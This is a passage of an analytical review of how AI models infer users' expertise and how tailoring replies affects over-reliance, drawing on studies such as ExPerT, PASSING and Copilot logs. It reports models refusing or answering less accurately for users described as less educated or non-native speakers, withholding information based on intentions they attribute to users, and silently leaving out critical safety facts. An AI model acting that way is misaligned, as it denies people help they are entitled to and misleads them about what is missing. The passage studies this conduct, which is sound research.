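The easiest signal to get is the question itself. Someone who asks whether renaming a column will break "dependent views" probably knows more about databases than someone who asks how to change a heading. But people copy technical terms from lecture notes, and experts often ask plain questions. In one example from *ExPerT*, a student who claimed expert knowledge asked for "everything" about two methods of dividing up processor time. A text-only version of the system labelled this student a novice because such a broad request sounds like a newcomer's.

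Wording also depends on how well a person writes English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they gave worse answers to requests with weaker vocabulary or organisation. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The effect is small, but it appeared without any deliberate tailoring. If an assistant also mistook clumsy English for ignorance, a data engineer writing in her second language would get an answer meant for a trainee.

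Typing rhythm is a less obvious signal. The ExPerT system records how long a person holds each key, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of deletions, and summarises these for each word. People who rated themselves as more expert typed technical terms faster and more evenly. Rhythm alone can also mislead. It made a beginner in chemistry look proficient because they typed fluently. Tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can slow an expert down. The experiment disabled copy and paste, but in ordinary use someone can paste a question and leave no rhythm to measure.

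An assistant with memory can use the user's history, but a user's knowledge varies from one question to the next, and an impression stored from one topic tends to carry over to others. In Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026), simulated users chatting about a dinner menu or a new television remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote notes for future conversations, and between 78% and 100% of the notes recorded the remark, often as a general trait. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models paid more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, and that systems retrieved memories even when they were irrelevant. A long record of good database questions could therefore make the data engineer look like an expert when she first asks about her company's reporting program.

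### Learning from the user's own ratings

The best-known result for inferring expertise comes from *ExPerT*, in which 40 students researched topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. Before each of their 1,270 queries, they rated their knowledge of its subject from novice (1) to expert (5). The system's estimates differed from these ratings by an average of 0.398 levels, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method in the main comparison.

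That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because 651 of the queries came from people who called themselves novices. The others comprised 245 from beginners, 209 from intermediates, 120 from proficient users and 45 from experts. A system that ignored the user and always guessed "novice" would have an average error of

(0 × 651 + 1 × 245 + 2 × 209 + 3 × 120 + 4 × 45) ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.95

So the best earlier method did worse than no inference at all. It also had less information than the ExPerT system, which saw ten other queries from the same person for each new query, each with that person's own rating. ExPerT was instructed to start from the person's usual level and normally move at most one step up or down. Its average error was already 0.488 with just the ten rated queries and the text, and adding typing rhythm only reduced it to 0.398. The system did worse when the ten examples came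 from other people, so much of its success came from having the user's own ratings.

The language model evidently made better use of the labels than conventional classifiers did, which had an average error of at least 0.865 when trained on each person's rated queries.

Together, the average error and the mean squared error (0.698), which gives extra weight to large mistakes, imply that between 25% and 32% of the estimates missed by at least one level. The system was also much worse at recognising experts than novices. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members the system finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group, was 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts.

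The original satisfaction test avoided these errors by using the students' own ratings to tailor the replies. Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. In a follow-up, 16 of the students returned and compared three replies to each of 522 queries they had written. Untailored replies averaged 3.59, replies based on the students' own ratings averaged 4.01, and replies based on the system's estimates averaged 3.98. The last two didn't differ significantly, so for satisfaction, using the estimates worked about as well as asking the students. However, the estimates relied on earlier answers to the same question.

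Students' self-ratings partly reflected their knowledge. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, those who had rated themselves novices in a subject averaged 5.1 to 5.8, and those who had rated themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. But a two-point gap is small enough that many people who rate themselves highly could still know little.

### Replies above and below the user's level

ExPerT's students were taking part in an experiment, whereas *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) examined 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo labelled each user's expertise on the same five levels from the user's messages alone, then inferred from Copilot's replies alone how expert a person Copilot seemed to be answering. In 57.4% of conversations, the replies suited a more expert reader than the user appeared to be, and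 in 4.23% they suited a less expert one.

Copilot may not have been estimating anyone's expertise, so these figures describe the level of its replies, not how accurately it judged people. The imbalance also comes partly from the scale, because the model labelled 63.9% of users novices and no reply can be pitched below novice level. Among the remaining 36.1%, about 12% got replies below their level (4.23 ÷ 36.1). Labelling errors bias the figures in the same direction, because an error in judging a reply to a novice can only make the reply look too advanced. Palta and colleagues had people check the labels, which makes gross errors less likely but doesn't remove this bias.

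Another model-based score estimated each user's satisfaction. Satisfaction was lower when Copilot's replies were less expert than the user, and it was negative on average once the gap reached one level. The pattern was stronger for complex tasks (*r* = −0.29) than for simple ones (*r* = −0.04). Replies at a proficient or expert level went with higher satisfaction even among novices. These are correlations between model estimates, but they suggest that a developer who relied on user ratings would hear much less about replies that were too hard to check than about replies that were too simple.

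### Asking questions before answering

An assistant can also find out what someone knows by testing them. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, built a system called PASSING that does this before it answers. In their example, someone asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. The system asks what "light-gathering power" means and how it differs from magnification. The user replies that a bigger aperture seemed to be mainly about zooming in. The system then asks how one would collect more rainwater, and the user guesses that a wider opening would help. The system uses these replies to place the user at the second of five levels and writes its answer to match. On average, PASSING needed only 1.2 rounds of questions.

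Cao and Huang tested it with two language models and two sets of questions. This is how often each arrangement identified the right level:

| | GPT-4o, academic questions | GPT-4o, school science | DeepSeek V4 Pro, academic questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro, school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| After asking simulated users | 77.1% | 87.4% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
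| After asking human participants | 68.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% | 56.0% |

The score in the top row is low because the queries held no clue to who was asking. Cao and Huang took ready-made exam questions and assigned them equally often to users at every level, so any method that relied on the text would be right about one time in five. Real novices and experts tend to ask different things, so with their own questions the gap between judging expertise from the query and asking the user would be smaller.

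The human participants weren't actual novices and experts either. Ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence each played all five levels, using a list of concepts to know and a guide to how a person at that level thinks. The guide and the system's own criteria came from the same theory of how people acquire skills. The 56% to 77% figures therefore partly measure how well the system recognised roles its designers described. A graduate student playing a chemistry expert from notes may be easier or harder to place than a real chemist.

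GPT-4o misjudged the expertise of 28 of 165 simulated users, and 21 of those 28 were experts whom it rated too low. On the academic questions, it recognised only one expert in 14. Perhaps one or two short answers give experts too little room to show what they know. An assistant like this would err in the opposite direction from Copilot.

### Two mistakes with different costs

If the assistant overestimates the trainee's expertise, she has to work out what two technical lines mean before she can check them. She may skip the check and rename the field, or she may disregard the reply, ask a colleague and avoid the mistake. Overestimation could therefore raise over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether people who can't follow an answer trust it or disregard it.

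If the assistant underestimates the engineer, its spreadsheet comparison is easy for her to follow but omits the technical details that would have conflicted with what she knows. For example, if her company's reports find fields by name, she would have immediately noticed a claim that they find each field by an internal number. The simple version gives only the conclusion, so she has to remember on her own how the reports work.

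Judging someone correctly can remove useful detail too, if the assistant responds to expertise by being brief. Cahyono tested this kind of loss with 100 everyday questions, such as where to put a petrol generator during a storm. Each had two or three critical facts that an answer should include, such as never running the generator in a garage. The models saw the same question with different notes about the user. The table gives the share of answers that left out at least one critical fact:

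| | No personal note | "Works in the relevant profession" | "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 9% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 14% |

(The professional note is a paraphrase.) Telling GPT-6 Luna that the user was a professional brought no benefit and made its answers significantly less complete. A preference for brevity harmed the answers far more. Li and colleagues' assistant was designed to give experts short replies, so its "expert" label would have worked partly like the note in the last column.

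Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers under the brevity note gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who overlooks the danger as a result makes an error of omission, which wouldn't count toward the rate of over-reliance because every sentence in the answer can be true. Cahyono didn't find that this led to worse decisions. When another model played the user and stated a plan, 22% of its plans were harmful or uninformed with the brevity note and 20% without it, not a significant difference. But that model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, as the engineer probably could and the trainee couldn't.

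### Do models answer less accurately when users seem less educated?

Some older models gave worse answers when told that the user had little education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those given without a biography. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education. The drop was smaller and less consistent on school-level science questions. Claude Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience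 of life in a small village, although it answered the same question for other users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were cruder than anything a normal user would write. *Who's Asking?* (2025) later found similar behaviour with other descriptions of the user. It examined 2,000 cases in which adding a description changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 229 of them, the model openly withheld information because of the intentions it attributed to the user.

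The newest evidence is more reassuring about education itself. In Cahyono's tests of late-2026 models, a note that the user had left school at 15 raised the share of incomplete answers by at most five percentage points, and no model's increase was statistically clear. But Cahyono counted missing facts, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted wrong and refused answers, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

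Lower accuracy would matter even if tailoring reduced over-reliance, because people would then see more mistakes. With *p* as the share of answers that are right and *O* as over-reliance,

mistakes accepted per 100 answers = 100 × (1 − *p*) × *O*

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time with standard replies and 85% of the time when it writes for a novice. Even if tailoring cuts over-reliance, the share of mistakes that novices accept, from 40% to 34%, they accept 5.1 mistakes per 100 answers instead of 4. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) gives some reason to worry that personalisation lowers accuracy. Small language models playing learners answered factual questions 10.5% less accurately, on average, after lessons from a personalised model than from a standard one. No people took part, and the personalisation drew on users' histories in general, not on their expertise.

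### How often can the assistant be wrong?

In adaptive automation, badly timed changes can cancel the benefit of well-timed ones, and wrong estimates of expertise could do the same to tailoring. Let *r*₀ be over-reliance with untailored explanations, *r*ₘ over-reliance with well-matched ones and *r*ₓ over-reliance with mismatched ones. If the assistant misjudges a share *e* of its users, over-reliance with tailoring is

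(1 − *e*)*r*ₘ + *e* × *r*ₓ

Tailoring helps only if this is below *r*₀. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate:

*e* < (*r*₀ − *r*ₘ) ÷ (*r*ₓ − *r*ₘ)

The top of the fraction is how much a correct judgment reduces over-reliance, and the bottom is the difference in over-reliance between a wrong judgment and a correct one. If, for illustration, people accepted 40% of wrong answers with untailored explanations, 34% with matched ones and 55% with mismatched ones, the break-even error rate would be (40 − 34) ÷ (55 − 34), or about 29%. ExPerT's error rate ranges from 25% to 32%, which includes values above and below break-even. With human participants, PASSING was wrong between 23% and 44% of the time, and only one of its four results was below 29%.

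This comparison is rough because the formula treats every mistake alike. Being one level out probably does less harm than being three levels out, and 97% of PASSING's estimates for simulated users were within one level. The direction of the mistakes also matters. Suppose over-reliance is 62% among people the assistant overestimates and 41% among people it underestimates, with the other rates as before. A system that overestimates 10% of users and underestimates 20% would lower over-reliance to 38.2%, while one that overestimates 20% and underestimates 10% would raise it to 40.3%, although both misjudge 30% of users. On these made-up figures, PASSING's tendency to underestimate users would be the less harmful error, but it could just as well be the more harmful one.

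If *r*ₘ is no lower than *r*₀, the break-even rate is zero or negative, and even an assistant that never misjudged a user's expertise would fail to reduce over-reliance. That could well be true for novices like the trainee, who can't verify an answer quickly however simply it is worded. Novices and experts should therefore have separate rates, since an average could hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

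To fill in the formula, researchers would have to measure all three rates in the same experiment and deliberately give some people explanations meant for a different level of expertise. The task could be simple. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice for five days from either ordinary models or models personalised using a survey or memories of earlier conversations. They then tested over-reliance by counting how many impossible uses for a household item people accepted from the AI.

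### Asking, showing and correcting

The simplest way to reduce the error rate is to ask the user. A general question about expertise would help little with the data engineer, who would truthfully say that she knows databases. Asking her "Have you worked with this reporting program before?" would help more. The assistant also needs to keep the answer up to date, because ExPerT's students raised and lowered their ratings within a session as they became familiar with a topic or ran into something unexpected.

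Test questions like PASSING's are harder to fake expertise on. They might also reduce over-reliance even without tailoring, because they get the user thinking about the problem before an answer appears. A fair trial would give every user the same questions and tailor the answer for only half of the users.

People may not tolerate being quizzed about their expertise for long. Cao and Huang trained their system on simulated users who sometimes refused to answer. Their volunteers rated the conversations at about 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5, but they had come to have such conversations. Someone who wants to rename a field quickly may find a quiz about databases insulting.

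An assistant could instead show its estimate, with a line such as "Written for someone who knows databases but not this program". In ExPerT's experiment, the model had instructions never to mention the user's expertise, so that participants couldn't tell which replies were tailored. That makes sense in a blind test, but in ordinary use, seeing the estimate would at least let the engineer know that a warning might be missing because of how the assistant judged her expertise, not because the change is safe.

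Disclosure has limits, though. Cahyono instructed the models never to leave out important information and to add a one-line notice if they left out details. Before this, between 18% and 54% of answers silently omitted a critical fact when the notes described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. The instruction cut that to between 2% and 8%. But the facts mostly stayed missing, with Gemini's share of incomplete answers falling only from 68% to 58%. A user who sees the notice still has to ask for the rest.

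Users could also change the level themselves, as with adaptable automation. People can notice a wrong level more easily than a wrong fact. The engineer can tell immediately that a reply is too basic, even if she misses the false claim in it. Suppose the assistant misjudges 40% of users, half of them correct it, and a tenth of the users it judged correctly switch to a level that doesn't suit them. The error rate falls to 26% (20% + 6%), just below the break-even rate of 29%.

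It is doubtful that people would use the setting this way. The Copilot results suggest that novices are content with expert-sounding replies, so novices whom the assistant overestimates may see nothing to correct. Drivers in Silva and colleagues' study also accepted more wrong directions when the system followed only their preferences. Users would probably correct underestimates more often than overestimates.

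A designer can also reduce the harm each misjudgment does. In Cahyono's most effective remedy, before the model saw any notes about the user, it listed the one to three points the user must know. It then wrote a simple answer that included them. The share of incomplete answers fell from 23–68% to 10–44%, but every model still did worse than it had without personal notes. For the question about renaming a field, the assistant would tell both the trainee and the engineer to open a report that uses the field and test it, however it tailored the rest of the answer. If this reduced over-reliance with mismatched explanations from 55% to 45%, the break-even error rate would rise from 29% to 55% (6 ÷ 11), and every error rate reported for ExPerT and PASSING would be below it.
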